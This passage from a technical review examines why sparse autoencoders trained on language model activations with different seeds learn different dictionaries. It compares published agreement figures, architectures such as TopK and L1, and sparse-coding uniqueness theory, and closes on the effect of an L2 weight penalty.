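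The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, came from SAEs with about 131,000 latents. The ratio of latents to input dimensions was the same as for the smaller models, so the dictionary grew along with the model, and we can't tell from this comparison which of the two lowered the agreement. Position in the network matters less. Agreement was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

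### Which latents recur

Paulo and Belrose checked whether the unpaired latents were noise, in which case the disagreement would matter less. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of every latent in two of the runs, based on 40 examples of its activity. The model then used each explanation to pick out which of 200 text passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the latent's score is the model's accuracy. The average score over all latents, paired and unpaired, was 0.72, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.62 and 0.80.

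Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One unpaired latent, which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scores 0.865, but its cosine similarity to the partner that the matching assigned to it is only 0.10. Another, which responds to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, scores 0.91 and has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to its partner. These are selected examples, but they show that a single run can miss patterns that a person would consider sensible.

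Latents that fire often tend to agree better across seeds than rare ones. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 if they fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, 0.84 if they fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 if they were in the most frequent group. The rarest and most frequent groups are small, with 127 and 33 latents out of about 16,000. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents had no counterpart in any other run and the most frequent had one in all of them, but many unpaired latents fired more often than the average latent that every run shared.

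A latent's firing frequency only weakly predicts whether it will recur in other dictionaries. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and tried to predict from one which of its latents would appear in the other two. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a latent that recurs above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. Firing frequency scored 61%. Crowding, measured as the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, scored 82%. Combining both with four other statistics raised the score to 87%.

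The latents that recurred were the crowded ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every run to find the isolated directions, and different runs to make different choices in crowded regions. Most of the matches were real, and not cases where a crowded latent passed the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. In crowded regions, the correlation between matched latents was even higher.

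### Dictionary size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings of their Pythia-160M SAEs one at a time. Agreement fell with more latents and with larger $k$, and rose with longer training.

Agreement between seeds can fall sharply as $k$ increases. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M's residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. They called a latent stable if it had a decoder match above 0.7 in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$.

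Dead latents explain part of the collapse at $k = 256$, where 69% of latents never fired, compared with 0.2% and 1.4% at the smaller values. But even among the latents that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed threshold of 0.7 with one fitted to each dictionary, in case 0.7 was too strict for $k = 256$. The share of matched latents rose to between 13% and 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% that the other two settings reached under the same rule.

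A more likely reason is that the activations have only 512 dimensions, so a code that may use 256 atoms at once is hardly sparse. Sparsity therefore does little to favour one dictionary over another. Lim and colleagues did not test this directly.

Setting $k$ too low can also make the dictionary worse. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data in which every point combined 8 of 40 true features, then trained SAEs with different values of $k$. The learned dictionary was closest to the true one at $k = 8$. It got worse quickly below that value, because the SAE had to merge or ignore features, and more slowly above it. Their results on real models loosely fit this pattern. Across values of $k$ from 20 to 640, agreement was highest at 20 for Pythia-160M and at 80 for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google.

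Dictionary size is a similar complication. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 true features. Agreement between runs was only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for their SAE with twice as many latents as true features. Runs can differ in which features they leave out when there are too few latents, and in how they use the extra latents when there are too many. No one knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE trained on one has too few latents or too many. It may well have both problems, with spare latents for common topics and too few for rare ones.

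Training time complicates all of these comparisons, because stopping when reconstruction error levels off can make dictionaries look more dependent on the seed than they would after longer training. Liu tracked reconstruction error and agreement between seeds in SAEs on the small transformer for the mod-113 task. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the data, and the decoders of two runs were then no more alike than random dictionaries. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to a final MMCS of 0.73.

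The lag also appears in SAEs on larger models. Liu confirmed it on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Among the latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$ that matched in both other runs or in neither, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In Song and colleagues' experiment, agreement for one of the architectures was still rising when training ended at 500 million tokens.

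Large dictionaries may therefore disagree partly because they need more training. Liu's results on layer 21 of Pythia-410M support this. He varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. At first, runs seemed to stop agreeing above a certain dictionary size. With enough training this threshold disappeared, and agreement at every size ended at about the same multiple of the random baseline.

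However, that plateau is not high. For 1,024 dimensions and dictionaries of this size, the random baseline is at most about 0.13, so even the highest multiple, 4.7, corresponds to an MMCS of at most about 0.6. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, many times more than most SAEs in this literature, and still shared only 42% of their features. Short training exaggerates the disagreement but is probably not the only cause.

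### TopK against L1

Researchers disagree on whether the activation function affects agreement between seeds, and in which direction. The earliest results, for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, were encouraging. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues trained such SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and compared each atom with its nearest neighbour in a run with another seed. They concluded that the two runs had learned similar features, even though the runs also saw different data. They showed this in a histogram and gave no overall score. The 94% match rate that Leask and colleagues reported also comes from L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 small.

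Braun and colleagues found an exception when they trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, still with an L1 penalty. Two of these runs learned quite different features. When they added a loss term for preserving the activations in later layers too, the runs became similar again. All three cases included the L1 penalty, so the penalty alone can't make dictionaries agree.

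Paulo and Belrose then compared architectures on GPT-2. Standard ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. (A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.) Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK reduces this overlap because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push one latent out of the top $k$ and bring in another, which may create more local optima for training to get stuck in.

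Song and colleagues found the opposite. They trained seven kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. For each kind they tried several levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest agreement. They repeated the experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds, so each Gemma score comes from a single pair of runs. The scores are PW-MCC:

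| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK (picks the largest activations across a whole batch) | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK (nests small dictionaries in larger ones) | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal (changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU (learns a firing threshold for each latent) | 0.495 | 0.741 |
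| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Song and colleagues describe the 30% overlap on Llama as a result for standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK SAEs. The mistake makes the two papers look more compatible than they are.

Song and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree well across seeds, based on a theorem they adapt from sparse coding. Two dictionaries must be the same up to the order and scale of their atoms if both reproduce the data exactly with $k$ active atoms per point, neither gives two different codes with $k$ active atoms the same output, and the data are varied enough. A TopK SAE fixes $k$ by construction, while an L1 penalty only encourages sparsity.

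The conditions are a long way from practice, though. Real SAEs never reach zero error, and the theorem guarantees uniqueness for a data set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

suitable points. For $k = 20$ and $m = 16{,}384$, that is about $10^{133}$, compared with the $5 \times 10^8$ tokens in the experiment. Far fewer points may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it. It makes high agreement for TopK possible without predicting it, just as the discontinuity makes low agreement possible.

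Differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement if theory can't. Dead latents are the best candidate because they lower PW-MCC, and Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of them. In the Pythia experiment, the distribution of matched cosines for these SAEs peaked at zero.

A rough calculation shows how many dead latents could explain the standard SAE's lower average. Suppose its live latents agreed as well as those of the TopK SAE, at 0.818, and its dead ones scored about 0.15, which is close to chance in 768 dimensions. About half of the latents would then have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.474. On Gemma, the same calculation gives just under a third. These shares are high but plausible for an L1 penalty. In one of Braun and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs, about 44% of the 46,080 latents had died by the end of training. Computing PW-MCC on live latents alone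 would test this explanation.

Dictionary size explains less of the difference between these results. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier, more optimistic results came from smaller SAEs than theirs. But Braun and colleagues' SAEs began with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, although fewer than that survived. In Song and colleagues' experiments, TopK kept its lead over the standard SAE on a different model with a dictionary four times as large.

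Training length doesn't explain the reversal either. Braun and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on about 410 million tokens and found them stable, while Song and colleagues used 500 million and found them the least stable of seven kinds. Longer training should raise agreement between TopK SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found low agreement on Pythia even though they trained theirs 16 times as long as Song and colleagues did.

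The choice of sparsity may explain more. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues compared each architecture at its best setting. Agreement for TopK depends so strongly on $k$ that TopK could rank higher at its best setting and lower at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues' sweep may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia, its best score came at the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. On Gemma, however, its best penalty was in the middle of the range, and it still came last.

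The scores of the other architectures are also hard to explain by the difference between TopK and L1 alone. Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty and do fairly well in both papers. JumpReLU ranks nearly last on Pythia but second on Gemma. Training details unrelated to the activation function can matter too, since *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a modified training method raises agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

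On this evidence, neither activation function is inherently more stable. TopK has an advantage when $k$ is small and the score counts dead latents, because it leaves few latents dead. Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1-trained SAEs agree more at equal sparsity remains unexplained. It comes from one model, GPT-2, which Song and colleagues did not test.

### Baselines side by side

The table below gives figures for ordinary SAEs, without any intervention to make them agree. "Strict" means a pair must match in both encoder and decoder, and "nearest neighbour" means a decoder cosine above 0.7 is enough.

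| Study | Model and location | Latents | Sparsity | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | TopK, $k$ not stated | strict share, two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,000 | TopK, $k$ not stated | strict share, two runs | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | $k = 20$ | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | L1 | PW-MCC | 0.47 |
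| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | $k = 80$ | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 8,192 | $k = 64$ | nearest neighbour in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 8,192 | $k = 256$ | nearest neighbour in both other runs | 3% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 12,288 | $k = 64$ | nearest neighbour in both other runs | 67% |
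| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-410M, layer 12 | 16,384 | $k = 64$ | nearest neighbour in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 12,288 | $k = 64$ | nearest neighbour in both other runs | 57% |

The last column can't be used to rank these studies, because an average cosine of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of features agree. Lim and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average best-match cosine of 0.80, but only 67% of the latents had a match in both of the other runs. That average is almost the same as the PW-MCC that Song and colleagues found for TopK on the same model. The two papers' results therefore broadly agree about how similar such dictionaries are, although Song and colleagues present theirs as good news about consistency, while Lim and colleagues emphasize the share of latents that matched, which leaves out a third of them.

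Several differences in method could explain the gap between that 67% and Paulo and Belrose's 42%, also on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder vectors to match too, use almost three times as many latents, and study the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream. They also train for eight times as many tokens and require a match in only one other run, but both of these choices should raise their figure. No one has varied these choices one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

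Published baselines vary even more than the table suggests. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports a baseline of under 2% by the strict rule, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues, who use the nearest-neighbour rule, find that a feature reappears in another run about 75% of the time on average. The two sets of SAEs might score very differently even under the same rule, since changing only $k$ lowered agreement from 64% to 3% in Lim and colleagues' experiment. To show that a method raises agreement, a study therefore needs a baseline with the same model, dictionary size, sparsity, training time and scoring rule.

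## Why the training objective does not settle on one dictionary

Two runs can disagree either because many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, or because the activations determine a single dictionary and training fails to find it. Mathematicians studying sparse coding worked out when data determine a single dictionary before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Their conditions are fairly general, but SAE training breaks most of them.

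### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse coding assumes that every activation has the form $x = Az$, where $A$ is a dictionary of $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions and the code $z$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. Both $A$ and $z$ are unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when the activations alone determine them, up to the order and scale of the atoms. They assume the spark condition, under which two different $k$-sparse codes never give the same activation:

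$$Az = Az' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'.$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has up to $2k$ non-zero entries. The condition therefore means that any $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. At most $d$ vectors can be linearly independent in $d$ dimensions, so $k$ can be at most $d/2$. Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 256$ in 512 dimensions are exactly at this limit, and only 3% of their latents were stable.

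If the spark condition holds and the codes are varied enough, any dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly with $k$-sparse codes must be the original one. The version of this result that Song and colleagues apply to TopK SAEs assumes that the competing dictionary also satisfies the spark condition, but Hillar and Sommer prove the result without that assumption.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that a random dictionary satisfies the spark condition with probability one when $d \ge 2k$. Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general.

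But the condition only rules out exact ties. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.999 are independent, and yet a little noise is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property measures the margin. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the constant $\delta_s$ as the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2 \le \|Az\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

holds for every $s$-sparse $z$. When $\delta_s$ is close to zero, any $s$ atoms behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors. When $\delta_{2k} < 1$, no $2k$-sparse vector except zero maps to zero, which implies the spark condition. For atoms of length one, $\delta_2$ is simply the largest absolute cosine between any two of them.

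Finding the sparse code requires a stricter condition on the dictionary. Even if the dictionary is known, trying every set of $k$ atoms takes too much computation, so a common substitute is to look for the code with the smallest L1 norm. Candes and Tao prove that this gives the right code if $\delta_k + \delta_{2k} + \delta_{3k} < 1/4$. For $k \ge 2$ each term is at least $\delta_2$, so no two atoms may have a cosine of 1/12 (about 0.083) or more. A random dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions fails this condition, since its typical nearest-neighbour cosine is about 0.14. In their experiments the method still worked far outside the proven range, but the guarantee doesn't cover dictionaries whose atoms are as close together as those of SAEs.

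### Which assumptions SAE training breaks

The uniqueness theorem for exact data requires every activation to be a sum of at most $k$ atoms, but an SAE always leaves some error. Garfinkle and Hillar extend uniqueness to noisy data. If a second dictionary reproduces every activation to within $\epsilon$, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. This holds only when $\epsilon$ is small, but the errors of real SAEs are not small. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave 10.8% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about a third as long as the activation's deviation from the mean.

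The theorems also require far more data than anyone has. Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random codes for each possible set of $k$ atoms are enough for a given dictionary. With $k = 20$ and 16,384 latents, this comes to about $10^{67}$ activations, compared with $10^{133}$ for a guarantee that covers every dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar don't require every set to appear, but for each atom, the sets that appear and contain it must have no other atom in common. Two features that always occur together fail this condition.

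Nobody knows the right number of atoms either. Suppose the true dictionary has $m$ atoms and the learned one has $\bar m > m$. Garfinkle and Hillar then guarantee the recovery of only

$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

true atoms, where $r$ is the number of required sets that contain each atom. Since $r$ is at least 2 whenever $k$ is, every surplus latent removes at least one atom from the guarantee, and nothing remains once the learned dictionary is twice as large as the true one. The bound is pessimistic, since Song and colleagues' synthetic SAEs with exactly this ratio still came close to the true features.

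The encoder is a less obvious problem. In sparse coding, an algorithm searches for the best code for each activation, but an SAE has to produce the code in one step, by multiplying the activation by a matrix and applying $\sigma$. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code when $k \ge 2$ and the atoms outnumber the dimensions, even if the activations determine the codes. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

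A short argument shows where the gap comes from. ReLU and TopK both pass active entries through unchanged. For latent $i$ to take the right value whatever else is active, its encoder vector must have a dot product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every atom that can be active alongside it. If any two atoms can be active together, this means

$$W_{\text{enc}}A = I_m .$$

The product on the left has rank at most $d$, while the identity matrix has rank $m$, so the equation has no solution when $m > d$.

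So even an SAE whose decoder held the true dictionary would make errors, and some other dictionary might reach a lower loss with the same kind of encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accordingly treats SAE training as sparse coding with the extra constraint that the encoder must be able to compute the codes. The gap also weakens Song and colleagues' case for TopK. They derive the spark condition by assuming an encoder that returns the exact code $z$ for every activation $Az$, but no encoder can do this for all $k$-sparse codes. They list as an open question whether the gap makes seeds disagree more.

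Even if only one dictionary fits the data, training may not reach it. Hillar and Sommer leave the question of convergence open. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to local optima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, but they say that one might have expected different optima to share more features than theirs did.

### A plane and two lines

Even with a perfect optimiser and encoder, the data may not determine the atoms. Suppose the activations fill a plane evenly in all directions, and an SAE has two perpendicular atoms to represent it:

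$$a_1 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad a_2 = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta).$$

For simplicity, let the codes take either sign. If both atoms can be active, they reconstruct every point exactly at any angle $\theta$. If only one can be active, the average error is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi$, or about 18%, of a point's squared length, also at any angle. Adding an L1 penalty doesn't change this, because the average L1 norm of the code is the same at every angle. Rotating the atoms has the same effect on the loss as rotating the data the other way, and evenly spread data look the same after a rotation. The final angle therefore depends on the initial weights, and so on the seed.

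The usual count of matches would not detect this. Ignoring order and sign, two such pairs of atoms are never more than 45 degrees apart, so every matched cosine is at least 0.707, just above the threshold of 0.7. Rotations in a plane alone therefore can't produce the unmatched latents of real SAEs. The shared region has to have more dimensions, where the atoms can differ more.

Now suppose that the activations lie on two lines through the origin and that only one atom can be active at a time. Atoms along the two lines reconstruct every activation exactly. An atom at an angle $\psi$ to its line loses a fraction $\sin^2\psi$ of the squared length of every point on that line. Only one pair of directions therefore gives zero error, and Hillar and Sommer's proof for $k = 1$ shows that a single point from each line is enough to determine that pair.

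This result depends on $k$ being right. If two atoms can be active, any two that aren't parallel reconstruct both lines exactly, so the objective of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ doesn't favour the correct pair. An L1 penalty still does. By the triangle inequality, the L1 norm of the code for a point of length one is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the point lies along an atom. When $k$ exceeds the number of features actually present, a TopK SAE may therefore fit several dictionaries equally well where an L1 penalty would favour one.

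### Stable and unstable features across 96 runs

Real activations presumably resemble the two lines in some parts of the space and the plane in others. The best evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on layer 7 of GPT-2. They used the same billion tokens in the same order for every run and varied only the initial weights.

By their cut-offs, 52.2% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 9.8% were unstable (in at most 5%). The remaining 38% fell in between, which is more than they suggest when they describe two separate groups with relatively few features between them. Since the average feature reappears about 75% of the time, those in the middle group must average about 60%, so many of them are neither reliable nor one-off.

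The unstable features are narrower than the stable ones and fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. One unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", while a stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. A language model wrote explanations of both kinds of feature. Among the explanations that predicted a feature's activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5, given only the explanations, told the two kinds apart in 88 of 100 cases.

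To see how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero, then measured how much the SAE's reconstruction changed and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with the altered reconstruction inserted. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones. Based on average firing rates, the unstable group would fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Even so, removing the unstable group changed the reconstruction only slightly and had a modest effect on prediction, while removing the stable group did much more damage. This doesn't make the unstable features worthless, because a feature with little effect on its own can still be part of a useful group.

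Their geometry suggests that they are not noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder vectors of the unstable features into a matrix and calculated its effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors really use:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $n$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $n$. For sets of equal size, the effective rank divided by the dimension was 0.59 to 0.65 for unstable features and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the range for unstable features corresponds to an effective rank of 450 to 500, far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

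They then tested whether different runs place their unstable features in the same subspace. They took the $r$ leading directions of the unstable features in run $a$ and calculated what share of the squared length of run $s$'s unstable features lies in the space that these directions span:

$$\frac{\|P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2},$$

where the columns of $X^{(s)}$ are the decoder vectors from run $s$ and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects onto the leading directions from run $a$. A high share would mean little by itself, since even a random subspace of 450 dimensions captures 59% of an unrelated vector's squared length on average. The more telling result is that directions from another run did almost as well as the run's own leading directions. A simple classifier gave similar evidence. Trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their decoder vectors, it worked nearly as well on another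 run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Their true dictionary had 100 atoms in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen atoms. The learned features for the 80 generic atoms reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the true atoms, while those for the atoms in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The spark condition predicts this instability, because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent.

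The plane can't be the whole explanation, though. If 20 latents in each run were spread around the same plane, nearly all of them would have a neighbour in the other run with a cosine above 0.7. We would expect a rate of 25% if the other run had only one latent in the plane, pointing in a random direction. Many of the learned latents must therefore bunch together or point partly out of the plane. This agrees with the overlap between the learned subspaces, which was clearly above chance but did not show that every run had recovered exactly the same plane.

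The synthetic data also contained information about the 20 atoms that the SAEs did not use. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were considerably closer to the true atoms than the SAE's own latents. But when they put the centres into the decoder, froze them and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so in this case the training objective did not visibly favour the more accurate atoms.

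### Telling the causes apart

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the disagreement, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Local optima | Runs disagree even where the data determine the atoms |
| Basis choice within a shared subspace | Unmatched latents from different runs span the same space and can replace each other in combination |
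| Spare capacity filled by rare patterns | Unmatched latents are rare and narrow, and larger dictionaries have more of them |
| Feature splitting | One latent in one run corresponds to several in the other |
| Too little training | Disagreement disappears as training continues |

Too little training is the easiest explanation to test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features was still growing slowly at the end. More training thus seems to stabilize features that already recur in some runs, but some features remain unstable.

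There is little evidence that feature splitting is the main cause. In Li's ablation tests on image models, several latents together could rarely replace a failed match. Paulo and Belrose argue against a related explanation, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one applies. A latent for words that start with L might not fire on "lion" because another latent already covers that word. Absorption gets worse with longer training, but agreement between their runs improved. They also found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

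The evidence for spare capacity is mixed. The unstable features are rare and tend to activate on word fragments, which fits it well. So does a synthetic experiment in which Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten clusters of very different frequency and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. Common clusters received more than their share of the latents. Their fitted formula assigns about 38 latents to the most common cluster and fewer than two to the rarest. A single SAE could therefore have more latents than it needs for common topics and far too few for rare ones, and both could make runs differ.

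Larger dictionaries are not always less stable, although the spare-capacity explanation predicts that they should be. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell in four of nine combinations of model and layer and rose in five. It fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Rarity also doesn't explain every unmatched latent. Many of the unmatched latents that Paulo and Belrose found fire more often than latents that appear in all their runs.

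Local optima and basis choice are harder to separate, because both leave runs with different dictionaries and similar losses. They differ in whether the data determine the atoms. Non-convexity alone doesn't prevent agreement, because TopK training can find the atoms when the data do determine them, at least on small problems. The generic features in the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues recurred almost every time, and the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues came very close to the true dictionary when they had the right $k$ and number of latents.

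The stability of features across seeds depends heavily on the structure of the activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture and procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Explanations of these features written by a language model could still score well, so a plausible explanation is no evidence that a feature will recur.

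Agreement also depends on the sparsity rule. On layer 7 of GPT-2, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 62 active latents on average, compared with 9.8% for TopK at $k = 64$. Among TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$. This fits the example of the two lines if $k$ is often larger than the number of features present. The discontinuity of TopK, which Paulo and Belrose suspect of creating extra local optima, could also explain the gap between TopK and L1, but it is less clear why it would make agreement fall as $k$ grows.

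Basis choice also has problems. If two runs had only rotated their atoms within a shared subspace, a weighted combination of latents from one run should be able to replace a latent from the other. Li found that this rarely worked. But Li studied only image models, and sparse codes are harder to combine than directions, so the result is mainly evidence against the simplest version of the idea. Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents recur more often. Under basis choice we might expect the opposite, since latents that share a smaller subspace should be more crowded. A looser version, in which runs approximate the same region with different and imperfect sets of atoms, fits the evidence better. Paulo and Belrose mention that this could happen if some of the model's features are nonlinear, because different seeds may approximate them with different sets of directions.

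Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way, and nobody has measured how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If training gets stuck in poor optima, a better optimiser should make the runs agree more and lower their loss. If many dictionaries are about equally good, an extra penalty or constraint can make the runs agree by favouring one of them, but the activations are then no evidence that this dictionary is the correct one.

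## What an L2 weight penalty does to matching

The simplest extra penalty is on the size of the SAE's own weights, which Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tried in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They argue that sparse codes alone leave the dictionary underdetermined, and that a weight penalty is the standard remedy for such problems in machine learning. On a small language model, the penalty raised the share of surviving latents that two runs have in common from under 2% to about 35%. It also eliminated about 90% of the latents, so part of that rise may have occurred only because small dictionaries agree more easily than large ones.

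### How the penalty shrinks a latent

The penalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}(z) + \lambda\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_F^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_F^2\big),$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $W$. The first two terms are the ordinary SAE loss, and the sparsity term is zero for a TopK SAE. Jedryszek and Crook also tried an L1 version, which sums absolute values instead of squares. The strength $\lambda$ means something only relative to the scale of the activations, and some implementations average over the weights instead of summing, which changes $\lambda$ by a constant factor. Values of $\lambda$ from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

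A simplified derivation shows what the penalty does to one latent in isolation. Suppose the latent represents a single signal, which is present with probability $p$ and has size $s$. When it is present, the activation is $sv$, where $v$ is a unit vector. Let the encoder vector be $ev$ and the decoder vector $fv$. The reconstruction is then $efsv$, and the average loss is

$$ps^2(1-ef)^2 + \lambda(e^2+f^2).$$

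For a given product $w = ef$, the penalty is smallest when $e = f$, and it then equals $2\lambda w$. Minimising $ps^2(1-w)^2 + 2\lambda w$ gives

$$w = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{ps^2} \quad\text{if } \lambda < ps^2, \qquad w = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

The quantity $ps^2$ is the average squared error the SAE would make if it left out this signal. A latent therefore survives only if it can reduce this error by more than $\lambda$. Jedryszek and Crook similarly compare the penalty to the minimum description length principle, under which a model should include a component only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the component's own description.

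Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, derived the same formula for an autoencoder without the function $\sigma$ and with one weight on each side. For linear autoencoders of any size, they proved that the penalty makes the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient is zero, so each surviving latent writes the direction it detects. The proof does not cover SAEs, which are not linear.

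Most SAE recipes hold the decoder vectors at length one, which makes the decoder's part of the penalty constant. Setting $f = 1$ in the loss above and minimising over $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{ps^2}{ps^2+\lambda}.$$

The encoder vector now shrinks but never reaches zero. With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, its length is 0.91 for a signal present 10% of the time and 0.09 for one present 0.1% of the time. If both norms were free, their product would be 0.9 for the first signal and exactly zero for the second.

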